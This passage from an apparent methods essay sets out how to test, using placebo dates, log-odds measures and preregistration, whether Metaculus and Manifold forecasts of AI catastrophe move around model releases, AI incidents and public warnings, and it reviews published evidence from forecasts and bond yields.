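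The pause letter was partly a response to GPT-4 and falls within that model's event window. The extinction statement is much easier to separate from model releases, since it came eleven weeks after GPT-4 and six weeks before Claude 2, but some people knew about it in advance.

### Leaks

Some outsiders see a new model before its release. Andrews and Farboodi note that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and that the British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 before it came out. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, bond yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before releases. If forecasts also move early, the event window has to start before release day, as it did for the profit announcements.

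The extinction statement leaked onto Manifold ten days before publication. On 20 May 2023, a user who knew about it created markets on whether another prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders with no inside knowledge pushed the May price down from 50% to 10%. By 23 May, another user had seen the text, signatories and release date and had told two others. All three bet on YES. The Center for AI Safety, which was organizing the statement, asked the market's creator to delete the market. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and the market stayed up.

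The price rose but at first stayed well below 100%. Some of the insiders had agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying at a low price without revealing themselves. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but still put the chance at 55% the day before publication. On the morning of 30 May, a signatory who had stayed up waiting for the web page bought enough to raise the price from 59% to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

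That market was about the statement, not about extinction, so it doesn't show that any catastrophe forecast moved early. But the insiders included people who worked in AI and traded on Manifold, and they knew that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed. If that changed anyone's forecast, these insiders could have acted on it a week before the public could.

The start of the event window should therefore depend on who could have known:

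| Type of event | Window opens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | 3 weeks before | Outside testers, rumors and announced launch dates |
| Laboratory disclosure | 3 weeks before | Staff, partners and journalists may know |
| Public warning | 2 weeks before | Signatories know |
| Incident that happens in public | The day before the first report | Nobody can know |

For the extinction statement, the window would open on 16 May, four days before the Manifold market. Placebo dates need windows of the same lengths, and researchers should report movement before and after the public date separately, because the early part of the window also picks up unrelated news. To estimate how much, they can use the public incidents. There was nothing to leak before a Grok episode, so any forecast movement in the three weeks before one can't be due to a leak.

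## Testing whether a shift is larger than chance

Once the events have dates, a researcher can measure how far each forecast moved around them, then check how often it moves that far when there is no event. Both steps are easy to get wrong when the forecast is only 1% or 2%.

### Measuring movement in log-odds

Suppose an incident takes one question from 1% to 2% and another from 25% to 40%. In percentage points, the second forecast has moved 15 times as far. On the log-odds scale, the two moves are almost the same size. The log-odds of a probability p are

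L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which gives −4.60 for 1% and −3.89 for 2%, a rise of 0.70. For 25% and 40% the values are −1.10 and −0.41, a rise of 0.69.

Log-odds suit forecasts because the same evidence shifts them by the same amount, whatever the starting probability. If a certain kind of incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, then under Bayes' rule it should double the odds of catastrophe. Doubling turns odds of 1 to 99 (1%) into 2 to 99 (about 2%), and odds of 1 to 3 (25%) into 2 to 3 (40%). In log-odds, both are increases of ln 2, or about 0.69. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) gives this as one reason for using the scale. Another is that log-odds have no floor or ceiling, so a forecast near zero still has room to fall.

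The *abnormal movement* around an event is then

AM = L(p after) − L(p before) − expected change

where the expected change covers the passing of time and any trend. For Manifold's market on a costly AI incident by the end of 2025, which stood at 8% in mid-October, two quiet weeks account for a change of −0.21. A price that stayed at 8% would therefore show an abnormal movement of +0.21. For the 2030 deadline the correction is only about 0.01. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, make the same assumption of constant risk when they spread a Polymarket price over the days before its deadline.

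Trends are harder to remove, because even rational forecasts can have them. Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a rational forecast only has to equal the probability-weighted average of its possible later values. A forecaster at 5% might have a 98% chance of being at 4.5% next month and a 2% chance of being at 29.5%. The average is still 5%, but the forecast will usually fall. A small fall is therefore the normal result on a low-probability question, and zero change is the wrong benchmark for an event window.

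Measuring shifts in log-odds also biases the average change downward for low forecasts. If a forecast of 2% is equally likely to go to 1% or 3%, the average probability stays at 2%, but the average log-odds fall by 0.14. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) includes a correction for this in its model of prices. An event study can correct for it more simply by subtracting the average change over placebo windows on the same question, since those windows have the same bias.

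Rounding is a bigger problem. A displayed 1% may be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a range of 1.11 in log-odds, which is wider than the step from 1% to 2%. A displayed rise from 1% to 2% could therefore be a move from 1.49% to 1.51% or a fivefold increase from 0.5% to 2.5%. The range shrinks to about 0.21 at 5% and 0.05 at 25%. Unrounded figures help where the downloaded history includes them, but forecasters also like round numbers, so a very low median tends to stay at exactly 1% for months and then jump.

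### The bond-yield study as a template

Andrews and Farboodi built their tests for bond yields, but most of the steps carry over to forecasts. They begin with the change in the yield from each trading day to the next, Δy(t), and fit the regression

Δy(t) = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j × 1{t = τ + j} + error

Here τ runs over the 30 release dates and j over the days of the window. The term 1{t = τ + j} is 1 if day t is j days after release τ (before it, if j is negative) and 0 otherwise. Each α_j is the typical change on day j of the window, and their sum is the typical movement over the whole window. The main version uses 30 trading days on each side of a release, and a shorter version uses 15. In a study of catastrophe questions, y would be the log-odds of the forecast after the correction for time.

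The regression separates the effects of releases whose windows overlap. Suppose every release raises a forecast by 0.2 on the first day and 0.1 on the second, and two laboratories release models on a Monday and a Tuesday. The forecast rises by 0.2 on Monday, 0.3 on Tuesday and 0.1 on Wednesday. Averaging the two-day windows gives (0.5 + 0.4)/2, or 0.45 per release, which is too high because Tuesday's rise is counted in both windows. The regression treats Tuesday's rise as the sum of the Monday release's second-day effect and the Tuesday release's first-day effect, so it recovers the correct total of 0.3 per release.

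This correction works only if all releases have the same effect and the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the effects probably differ between releases, but argue that an imperfect correction is better than none. It is also doubtful that effects add up on Metaculus, because a forecaster who sees two alarming stories in a week may update once for both. On quiet questions, most daily changes are zero, so weekly data make more sense. Björkegren adds a constant to the regression to absorb the general trend, and a study of catastrophe questions would need one too.

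To find out how large a movement chance can produce, Andrews and Farboodi draw 30 random trading dates as placebo dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real list, and rerun the whole regression. They repeat this 5,000 times. If 50 of the placebo results are higher than the real one, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 51/5,001, or about 0.02. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the p-value above zero. Drawing within each year matters because 16 of the 30 releases came in 2025, and a draw from the whole period would compare those releases with quieter times.

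The placebo test needs no assumption about how yields behave, so it works even when forecasts are stale or jumpy. But it assumes that every date within a year was equally likely to be an event date. This is roughly true of releases, although a laboratory may hurry out a model because a rival has just released one. It isn't true of incidents. All five on the list in the previous section fell within ten days of a release, so random dates are the wrong comparison for them. As a check, Andrews and Farboodi also run the test with placebo dates drawn only from other kinds of event, such as central-bank meetings and technology conferences. An incident study could draw its placebo dates from model releases that had no incident nearby, which would show whether the incident had any effect beyond that of the release.

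Existing attention to AI is also a problem. It is part of the reason an incident gets twenty news reports, and forecasters who are reading about AI update more often. One remedy is to match each event window with placebo windows that followed similar levels of activity on the same question. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) similarly compares each market with its own matched baseline to study whether large price moves lead journalists to cite the odds.

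The time-shift test does not assume that event dates are random. It keeps the release dates fixed and slides the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, repeating the regression at each of the 399 positions. If releases move yields, the result should be most extreme when the series is in its true position. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains why shuffling individual days would not work: it breaks the link between one day and the next and makes real patterns look rarer than they are.

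If the true position gives the highest of 399 results, the correct bound on the one-sided p-value is 1/200 rather than 1/399, because neighboring positions give nearly the same result and so are not separate tests. Harris (2020) proves this bound in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*. Call a position a peak if its result is higher than every other result within N steps on either side. Two peaks can't be within N steps of each other, since each result would have to be higher than the other. Any N + 1 positions in a row therefore contain at most one peak, so the probability that the true position is a peak by chance is at most 1/(N + 1), which is 1/200 when N = 199.

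Harris tried the shift test on simulated pairs of series that tended to stay in one state for a while. A standard test usually found a link between unrelated series. The shift test did so in only 10 of 1,000 runs, and it detected a real link in 869 of 1,000.

The test requires the series to be stationary, meaning that its changes follow the same pattern throughout. Forecasting questions aren't, because they move more in their first weeks than after many people have joined, and the pattern also changes as deadlines approach and Manifold users add liquidity. Metaculus's changes to automatic withdrawals in June 2025 may have altered it again. The test also needs a long history. Andrews and Farboodi had to drop every release after 7 July 2025 to leave room for the shifts. With weekly data, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 requires shifts of at least 39 weeks each way, so a test on the Metaculus question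 about a population below 5,000, which opened in August 2024, could not include any event before about June 2025.

In a third test, Andrews and Farboodi rank the releases by how far yields moved and again by how far the Metaculus arrival forecast moved, and measure how well the two rankings agree. They then shuffle one ranking 5,000 times to see how often a random ordering agrees at least as well. Replacing yields with a catastrophe question would show whether the releases that shortened forecasters' timelines most also raised their estimates of catastrophe risk most. The test works unusually well with few events. Five events can be ranked in 120 ways, so perfect agreement has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

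The shuffling assumes that every ranking was equally likely. This assumption fails if a question gets stuck near 1% or 99% partway through the period, because all the large moves will then fall on the early events. Many events will also tie at zero change while a question is at 1%. The same people often forecast on both questions, so agreement between the two rankings may only mean that a wave of newcomers joined both.

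Testing many questions at once raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent questions and no real effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Andrews and Farboodi faced the same problem with bonds of many maturities. They compare the largest result among all the bonds with the largest in each placebo draw, and do the same with the smallest. This accounts for correlation, because bonds that move together also do so in the placebo draws. They report one corrected p-value for each method and window length, and note that anyone who wants a single answer from the two windows should double the smaller p-value.

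A test on catastrophe questions would also need to divide each question's result by its usual spread over placebo draws, to make the questions comparable. Otherwise, a volatile Manifold market would supply the largest movement in nearly every draw, and the Metaculus questions would almost never affect the test.

Andrews and Farboodi also repeat the analysis after leaving out every possible set of one, two or three releases. With 30 releases, that makes 4,525 reruns. With five incidents, there are only 25, and leaving out three incidents leaves two, which is too few for a study. Dropping one at a time is still worthwhile because it shows whether the result depends on a single incident, such as a bad week for Grok.

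### Do forecasters move too much?

A crowd might jump after every alarming story and drift back a month later. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for this that needs no event dates at all. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, on average,

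sum of squared changes = fall in p(1 − p)

If the current forecast is p and the next is p + d, a rational forecaster expects d to be zero on average. The average of (p + d)² is then p² plus the average of d². Uncertainty, measured as p − p², must therefore fall on average by exactly the average of d², so someone who keeps changing their forecast without becoming more certain is changing it too much.

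The extinction question by will_aldred, for example, had readings of 1%, 7% and 2%. The squared changes add up to 0.06² + 0.05² = 0.0061. Uncertainty rose from 0.0099 to 0.0196, an increase of 0.0097. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is therefore 0.0061 + 0.0097 = 0.0158, which looks like an overreaction.

But a rational forecaster could have produced the same path. Suppose she starts at 1% and expects a safety test that has a one in seven chance of going badly. Her forecast falls to 0% if the test goes well and rises to 7% if it goes badly. After a bad result, later news either lowers her forecast to 2% or, in about one case in twenty, confirms that the catastrophe will happen.

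| Path | Chance | Squared changes | Fall in p(1 − p) | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 0% | 85.7% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | −0.0098 |
| 1% → 7% → 2% | 13.6% | 0.0061 | −0.0097 | +0.0158 |
| 1% → 7% → 100% | 0.7% | 0.8685 | 0.0099 | +0.8586 |
| Average | | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0 |

The rule holds for the average but not for any of the three paths. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single path can move too much to be consistent with rational updating, but the threshold is high. For a path starting at 1%, the squared changes would have to add up to about 0.2, which takes 55 swings of six points each. A single path can never move too little to be rational, so a question that stays at 2% for three years is no evidence that its forecasters are inattentive.

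The test gets its statistical power from pooling many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people forecasting 291 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. In a later experiment and in betting and financial markets, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If that applies to AI forecasts, they could move too much after a minor chatbot scandal and too little after a highly informative accident.

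For catastrophe questions, though, the pooled test has two serious problems. The first is that it needs a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, the squared changes should add up to at least 3, which would take nearly 500 paths like will_aldred's. The second is that no catastrophe has happened. Leaving the third path out of the table makes the average excess movement negative, so a researcher whose sample contains only paths that end without a catastrophe would conclude that rational forecasters had moved too little.

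Noise, by contrast, increases measured movement. If a careless bet takes a Manifold price from 5% to 10% and a second bet takes it back, the two add 0.005 to the movement even though no one has learned anything. A forum post, *Is Metaculus slow to update*, found signs of similar noise in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. A rise one day tended to precede a fall the next, mostly on questions with few predictions. On the busiest questions, changes were if anything slightly more likely to continue in the same direction. Such patterns need careful handling because *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) shows that ordinary regressions can find them in perfectly rational forecasts. Still, they are another reason to average over several days.

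### How many events, and how large a shift

The simplest test counts the events whose movement was above that question's median movement over placebo windows. If events have no effect, each movement has an even chance of being above the median. With five incidents, the chance that all five fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, so five incidents can never reach the usual 0.05 threshold in this test. The Metaculus malfunction question with the 100-death threshold, probably the best one for incidents, was open for only four of the five, and the chance that all four fall on the same side is 0.125.

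A researcher who commits in advance to testing only for a rise can halve the p-value of a two-sided sign test, which lowers it from 0.063 to 0.031 when five out of five shifts are upward. But an incident might also lower some forecasts by making regulation more likely, and the researcher could not then report a fall as significant.

Including more incidents makes it easier to distinguish a shift from chance, but the improvement is slow. The last column below assumes that an incident moves the forecast more than usual four times out of five.

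| Incidents | Needed on the same side for p < 0.05 | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 26% |
| 12 | 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% |

Tests that use the size of each movement can do better, but they are limited on quiet questions because the median responds slowly to new forecasts. Suppose a Metaculus question has 76 forecasters and a community prediction of 2%, and the forecasts are normally distributed on the log-odds scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two thirds lie between 0.5% and 8%. Three new forecasters join in the month after an incident. Because recent forecasts count for more, these three get about 17% of the weight. If all three enter high numbers, the community prediction rises to only about 3%, whether they enter 4% or 90%.

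About 40% of this crowd forecasts above 3%, so even without an incident, three ordinary newcomers would all forecast above 3% about 6% of the time. Counting equally large falls as well raises that to 12%. Even if an incident terrifies everyone who hears about it, it can't produce a statistically convincing shift within a month on a question with so few newcomers.

The same assumptions determine the smallest change of opinion that a study would detect 80% of the time. The busier question has 142 forecasters and gets 12 new ones a month, about as many as Metaculus considers enough to move the figure substantially.

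| Incidents averaged | Quiet question (3 newcomers a month) | Busier question (12 a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undetectable | From 2% to about 9% |
| 5 | From 2% to about 8% | From 2% to about 4% |
| 12 | From 2% to about 5% | From 2% to about 3% |

These calculations are rough and optimistic. They assume that every incident has the same effect on everyone, that newcomers are otherwise typical of the crowd, and that their forecasts are independent. Forecasters who read the same essays will also move together in ordinary months, so a shift must be larger to be detected. With real forecast histories, a researcher should use the data instead of a bell curve, by adding an artificial shift to the forecasts that arrive after randomly chosen dates, running the full test, and increasing the shift until the test finds it in 80% of the runs.

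### What a null result can mean

A confidence interval is more informative about a null result than a p-value is. If the average abnormal movement is 0.1 in log-odds and the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3, the interval rules out a typical rise in the forecast from 2% to 3%, which would be 0.42. If the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.0, the forecast may have doubled, halved or stayed the same.

It is best to choose beforehand the smallest shift that matters. With a limit of 0.4, a researcher could claim there was no important reaction if the interval lies entirely between −0.4 and 0.4. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The claim would apply only to the displayed figure. On the quiet question above, everyone's estimate could rise from 2% to 5% while the displayed figure rose by only about 0.15 in the first month.

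Even a precise null result can have more than one explanation. Forecasters may have expected incidents of this kind and already allowed for them, or opinion may have changed between the dated events, a possibility Björkegren raises for bond yields. A null result can show that this crowd did not treat the incidents as informative about the danger, but not that the incidents were uninformative.

### A plan to register in advance

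The previous sections leave a researcher with dozens of reasonable choices, and trying them all until one gives p < 0.05 would defeat the purpose. The choice of events alone can decide the answer. When Björkegren added models that anyone can download to the list of releases, the average movement in bond yields shrank to roughly zero. Publishing the plan before looking at the histories removes this freedom. A workable version might look like this:

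| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Question for incidents | Metaculus malfunction question, 100 deaths or $1 billion |
| Question for releases | Manifold market on a $1 billion incident, 2030 deadline |
| Comparison questions | One arrival question; one catastrophe question about any cause |
| Releases | The 30 dates, with the longer list as a check |
| Incidents | Every incident that passes a fixed threshold of early news coverage |
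| Measure | Abnormal movement in log-odds, from three-day averages before and after |
| End of window | Six weeks after the event on Metaculus, two weeks on Manifold |
| Too little activity | Drop windows with fewer than √N updates on Metaculus or five traders on Manifold, for events and placebo dates alike |
| Main test | 5,000 placebo draws within each year; for incidents, a second set drawn from releases with no incident nearby |
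| Threshold | p < 0.025 for each of the two main questions |
| Smallest shift of interest | 0.4 |

Splitting the usual 0.05 significance threshold between the two main questions keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Everything else, including the time-shift test, the rankings and the other catastrophe questions, would count as exploratory. Dating incidents also needs a written procedure. For each of 256 geopolitical events, Fan and colleagues had an AI agent run two independent searches for the first public report, and a third to settle disagreements. They dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours or conflicted with the market, and kept 208.

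Preregistration is weaker protection for 2023–2025 events than for future ones, because anyone who follows these questions has already seen some of the charts. A researcher who remembers that one forecast went from 1% to 7% in the winter of 2024–2025 can't choose a window for that winter without being influenced by that memory. It is better to settle the details of the plan on the old events and then apply it unchanged to incidents and releases that have not happened yet.

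## What the forecasts did around model releases

Forecast changes around model releases are much better documented for questions about when general AI will arrive than for questions about catastrophe. Two versions of Andrews and Farboodi's paper report how Metaculus users changed their arrival forecasts, though only the earlier version tests whether chance could explain those changes. For catastrophe questions, the published record consists of a few readings taken months apart.

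### Seventeen earlier, thirteen later

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi use a question, with more than 1,900 forecasters, about when a single system will pass a difficult Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They compare the median forecast date 15 trading days before each of 30 model releases with the median 15 trading days after. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

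A fair coin tossed 30 times gives a split at least this uneven 58% of the time. The count is even weaker evidence than that suggests, because many of the windows cover nearly the same days. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out within a week of each other, so a single swing in the forecast would probably count three times. Grouping releases less than eight days apart reduces the 30 dates to 23. The count also gives a one-day shift the same weight as a two-year shift.

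A coin may be the wrong comparison anyway, because arrival dates drift even when nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks general AI has the same chance of arriving every year, with yearly rate λ. The median wait is then

ln 2 / λ

which stays the same however long the forecaster has already waited. The median *date* therefore moves one day later with every day that passes. Over a window of about six weeks, it should move six weeks later if there is no news. A forecaster who thinks arrival is nearly impossible in the next few years has much less reason to move the date, so the size of this drift depends on the shape of the forecast.

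The drift seems to have been real for part of the period. The median on the demanding question was October 2031 in spring 2023 and August 2033 at the end of 2024. It put general AI about eight and a half years away both times, although 11 of the listed releases had come out in between. If the date usually moved later in those months, an "earlier" result is more impressive than a comparison with a coin toss suggests, but it is less impressive in the months before, when the date was falling fast. Placebo dates would settle which of these matters more, but the July 2026 version doesn't apply them to Metaculus. It uses the forecasts to sort releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI, and to rank the releases to compare them with movements in bond yields. Neither use shows whether Metaculus forecasts move more around releases than at other times.

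### Human-level AI before 2040

A second Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, leaned more clearly in one direction:

| Date on the demanding question | Releases | Chance before 2040 rose | Fell | Flat | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved earlier | 17 | 7 | 1 | 9 | +1.3 points |
| Moved later | 13 | 3 | 1 | 9 | +0.5 points |

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that even the releases they had labeled bad news were, on average, mildly good news about whether human-level AI would arrive by 2040. The forecast changed around 12 releases, rising in ten cases. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time.

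But this forecast was already climbing steeply from January to June 2022, before any of the 30 releases, and it rose again after ChatGPT came out that November. From fall 2023 it was consistently above 95%, which explains most of the flat results. Nearly all of the movement in the table therefore comes from the seven release dates in 2022 and 2023. The averages in the table add up to about 29 points, or roughly 4 points for each of those seven. Randomly chosen windows from the same months would also show rises, and nobody has published how large they would be.

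### The test in the 2025 version

The September 2025 version includes a comparison with placebo dates. Andrews and Farboodi looked at releases in 2023 and 2024 and the easier question about "weakly general" AI, which must pass a Turing test, answer exam questions and play an old Atari game but doesn't need robotics. The number of forecasters grew from over 600 to over 1,500 during those two years.

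They measured how the typical forecast changed from 15 days before a release to 15 days after, and compared this with the changes around randomly chosen dates. The median arrival date and the 25th percentile, the date by which forecasters saw a one-in-four chance of arrival, both moved earlier by more than chance would easily explain. The 75th percentile also moved earlier, but the evidence was weaker. The dates on the demanding question showed no clear change and, if anything, moved slightly later.

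This is the best published evidence that Metaculus forecasts respond to releases. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews described it as "larger [positive] movements" in Metaculus users' beliefs around the release dates. However, the underlying test shows only that the typical movement was toward an earlier date, not whether forecasts moved more than usual in either direction. The difference matters because some releases disappoint, which could move forecasts later. For bonds, the same version of the paper tested both and found that the direction of the movements was unusual but their size was not.

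The results for the two questions plausibly differ because a better chatbot is direct evidence about Turing tests and exam questions but little evidence about robots. Andrews and Farboodi similarly suggest that forecasters saw the releases as progress toward weakly general AI but thought the stricter definition needed more fundamental advances. The difference could also be due to chance, since testing three points of the forecast on each of two questions gives six opportunities for a false positive.

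The median forecast date for weakly general AI was 30 October 2027 in early December 2022 and March 2027 at the end of 2024, so it moved only seven or eight months earlier in two years. If it typically moved earlier around the 17 release dates in that sample, then either the typical movement was small or the date moved later again between releases. Movement back between releases could mean that forecasters reacted to each release only temporarily, or that their reactions lasted but the date otherwise drifted later as time passed. Distinguishing these explanations requires following the forecast for more than 15 days after each release.

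The 25th percentile moved well before release day. Leaks could explain this, but so could earlier releases, because this version does not correct for overlapping windows. It also draws placebo dates from both years combined, although 11 of the 17 release dates were in 2024. If the forecast behaved differently in the two years, the placebo dates are a slightly unfair comparison.

### Most of the change came before the listed releases

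In the year to spring 2023, the median on the demanding question moved from mid-2057 to October 2031. That shift is much larger than any reported around a single release, and much of it came before ChatGPT.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | Demanding question |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 2036, then 2033 within a week | Mid-2057 |
| December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | – | October 2031 |
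| End of 2024 | March 2027 | August 2033 |

A fall of nearly 26 years in twelve months averages about three years in every six weeks, so any six-week window that year would probably have contained a large move toward an earlier date. A release would have had to bring the date forward by well over three years to stand out. Someone who looked only at the windows around ChatGPT and GPT-4 could easily credit those releases with a movement already under way.

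The early part of the decline also doesn't fit the release hypothesis very well. The papers and demonstrations of spring 2022, such as PaLM and DALL-E 2, were news about AI, but the public could not use PaLM. Forecasters apparently didn't need to try a model to change their minds. An event study leaves this period out if it starts with ChatGPT or dates events only by public release.

The largest recorded change in arrival forecasts isn't evidence that public releases move them. Releases may still have an effect. Forecasters may have learned from papers in 2022 because that was where the surprises appeared, and from products later.

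### Bond yields

Researchers have also studied bond yields around the same releases. Andrews and Farboodi find that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Corrected for the number of bonds tested, the placebo p-value is 0.04 for windows of 15 trading days on each side and 0.13 for windows of 30. Björkegren finds a similar fall for closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, but a rise for open ones, which anyone can download. Fifteen trading days after a release, 30-year yields had fallen by about 0.18 percentage points for closed models and risen by about 0.13 for open ones, so the two effects nearly cancel out when combined.

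The bond results suggest that the changes on Metaculus were not only noise, because noise should be unrelated to what bond traders did in the same weeks. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast arrival date moved earlier (p = 0.007), with nothing unusual around the other 13 (p = 0.98). When they ranked the releases by the movement in each series, the rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 for 20-year bonds. Agreement this good across the set of bonds would be rare by chance (p = 0.003).

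That supports the release hypothesis for arrival questions, but the agreement between the rankings disappears when the windows are twice as long (p = 0.44). Björkegren, whose list includes many more open models, finds no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. He also finds that the date shifts by similar amounts around open and closed models, even though yields move in opposite directions. The pace of AI, as measured on Metaculus, therefore doesn't seem to explain why bond traders react differently to the two kinds of release.

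In a simple economic model, the falling yields would mean that each release lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world of unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points, or by 0.2 in the 2025 version, which used a different sample and different bond data. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes surprisingly large and discuss other explanations that have nothing to do with extinction. For example, AI might shift wealth toward people who save more, or make government debt safer by raising growth. Yields also reflect the combined probability of extinction and plenty, so they could fall even if investors came to think extinction was more likely, as long as their estimate of the chance of plenty fell by more.

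### The Ragnarök figures doubled

Between June 2022 and September 2023, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 implied by the Ragnarök questions on Metaculus rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, and the implied chance that AI kills nearly everyone rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. In log-odds, the increases are 0.73 and 0.79.

These are not two separate pieces of evidence, because the second figure is the first one multiplied by the chance that an AI catastrophe kills nearly everyone. Dividing one by the other gives that chance:

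1.56 / 3.06 = 51% in June 2022

3.39 / 6.16 = 55% in September 2023

Forecasters came to think an AI catastrophe was twice as likely as before, but only slightly more likely to cause extinction if it happened. About nine tenths of the rise in the extinction forecast therefore comes from the rise in the catastrophe forecast.

The catastrophe figure also depends on the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause. If that forecast had doubled and nobody had updated the question about AI's share, the implied figure for AI would have doubled too. The separate forecasts for both dates would show whether this happened. The figures for both dates also need to come from the same Metaculus aggregate. They probably do, because the extinction figures are close to the 3.66% that the older "Metaculus prediction" once implied and far from the community prediction's 12.16%.

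Even if the rise is genuine, two readings 15 months apart can't show when it happened. Four dates on the release list fall between the readings: ChatGPT, Bard, GPT-4 (with Claude 1) and Claude 2. So do the Bing incident, the pause letter and the extinction statement. The windows around the four releases cover more than a third of the 15 months, so more than a third of the rise would have fallen inside them even if the forecast had risen steadily, without responding to any event.

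The two readings show that catastrophe forecasts rose over roughly the same period that forecast arrival dates for AI moved sharply earlier. That is what one would expect if forecasters concluded, whether on release days or gradually, that dangerous AI was coming sooner.

### AI's share of the blame

The Ragnarök question with the most forecasters asks whether AI will be the cause if a catastrophe happens. It has four readings from the later period. The table's last column counts releases on the 30-date list, which ends in December 2025.

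| Period | Forecast | Change in log-odds | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to early 2025 | 30% to 40% | +0.44 | 0 to 5 |
| Early 2025 to October 2025 | 40% to 27% | −0.59 | 7 to 12 |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 27% to 25% | −0.10 | At least 4 |

The forecast rose only in the period with the fewest listed releases and fell furthest in the period with the most. By June 2026, it was lower than it had been before any of the 16 releases of 2025. If each release had raised it permanently, something else must have lowered it by more.

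That something could be greater fear of other dangers, such as nuclear war, which would lower AI's share. Releases might also raise the forecast for a few weeks before the effect wears off, and readings eight months apart would not show this. The table is evidence against a lasting, cumulative effect on this question but provides very little evidence about a temporary one.

The rise in the winter of 2024–2025 is the most interesting movement, partly because will_aldred's question about extinction after AGI also rose, from 1% to 7% between its readings for the same period, and then fell back too. This makes it less likely that the rise was an accident on one question. But the same people may have forecast on both questions, and because recent forecasts count for more, a few dozen worried visitors could have moved both.

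Whether this rise counts as a response to releases depends on which version of the list one uses. The September 2025 version includes OpenAI's o1 on 5 December, Google's Gemini 2.0 on 11 December and DeepSeek V3 on 26 December, which places the rise in a cluster of releases. The July 2026 version has no entry that winter until 30 January, so the rise could have happened entirely between releases. The later version makes three reasonable changes: it dates o1 by its September preview, dates Gemini 2.0 by its wider release, and puts DeepSeek V3 in a supplementary list.

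Manifold's market on a costly AI incident by the end of 2030 allows a comparison over a shorter period. Three listed dates, including the release of GPT-5, fell between its readings in July and October 2025. After the correction for time, the price rose by only about 0.1 in log-odds, and even that is uncertain because the July price may have been out of date.

### How large a response to expect

A small response is hard to tell from no response, so it helps to work out how much a release *should* move a catastrophe forecast. Metaculus forecasters have put the risk from AGI at 50% if it arrives between 2025 and 2030, and at 29% if it arrives between 2030 and 2040. Suppose an impressive model persuades them to move ten percentage points of probability from the later period to the earlier one. The overall risk should then rise by

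0.10 × (0.50 − 0.29) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points. If the probability was evenly split between the two periods beforehand, the risk goes from 39.5% to 41.6%. In log-odds, this is a rise of 0.09, less than a quarter of the 0.4 that the plan in the previous section set as the smallest shift of interest.

Ten points is a large change for one release. The forecast for human-level AI before 2040 rose by only about 4 points per release in 2022 and 2023, when it still had room to rise. A 4-point shift between the two periods would add 0.8 points of risk.

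The effect would be smaller still on most catastrophe questions, because their forecasts are far lower. Forecasters who are over 95% sure of human-level AI by 2040 and see at least a 29% risk from it should put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 27%, but the Ragnarök questions implied 6.16% in September 2023. Differences in wording may explain part of this gap, and the two sets of questions probably attract different people. If the Ragnarök risk rose in the same proportion as in the calculation, by about 5%, it would go from 6.2% to 6.5%. A question at 2% would go to 2.1%, which a rounded display would still show as 2%.

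The calculation assumes that a release changes only the expected date. A release could also change the risk at any given date, raising it if the model behaves badly in its safety tests or lowering it if the model is unusually easy to control. Those effects might be much larger than 2 points. Faster progress alone could hardly produce a jump of five or ten points after a release, so a jump that large would suggest that forecasters had learned something about danger or that different people had started forecasting.

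Over longer periods, earlier arrival can account for much more. Moving all of the probability from the 2030s to the late 2020s would raise the risk from 29% to 50%, a relative increase of about 70%. The Ragnarök figure for an AI catastrophe rose by about 100% between June 2022 and September 2023. In spring 2022, the median arrival date was still in the 2050s. If forecasters thought arrival that late was even safer than arrival in the 2030s, the change in dates was large enough to explain the whole rise without any change in how dangerous they thought AGI itself was.

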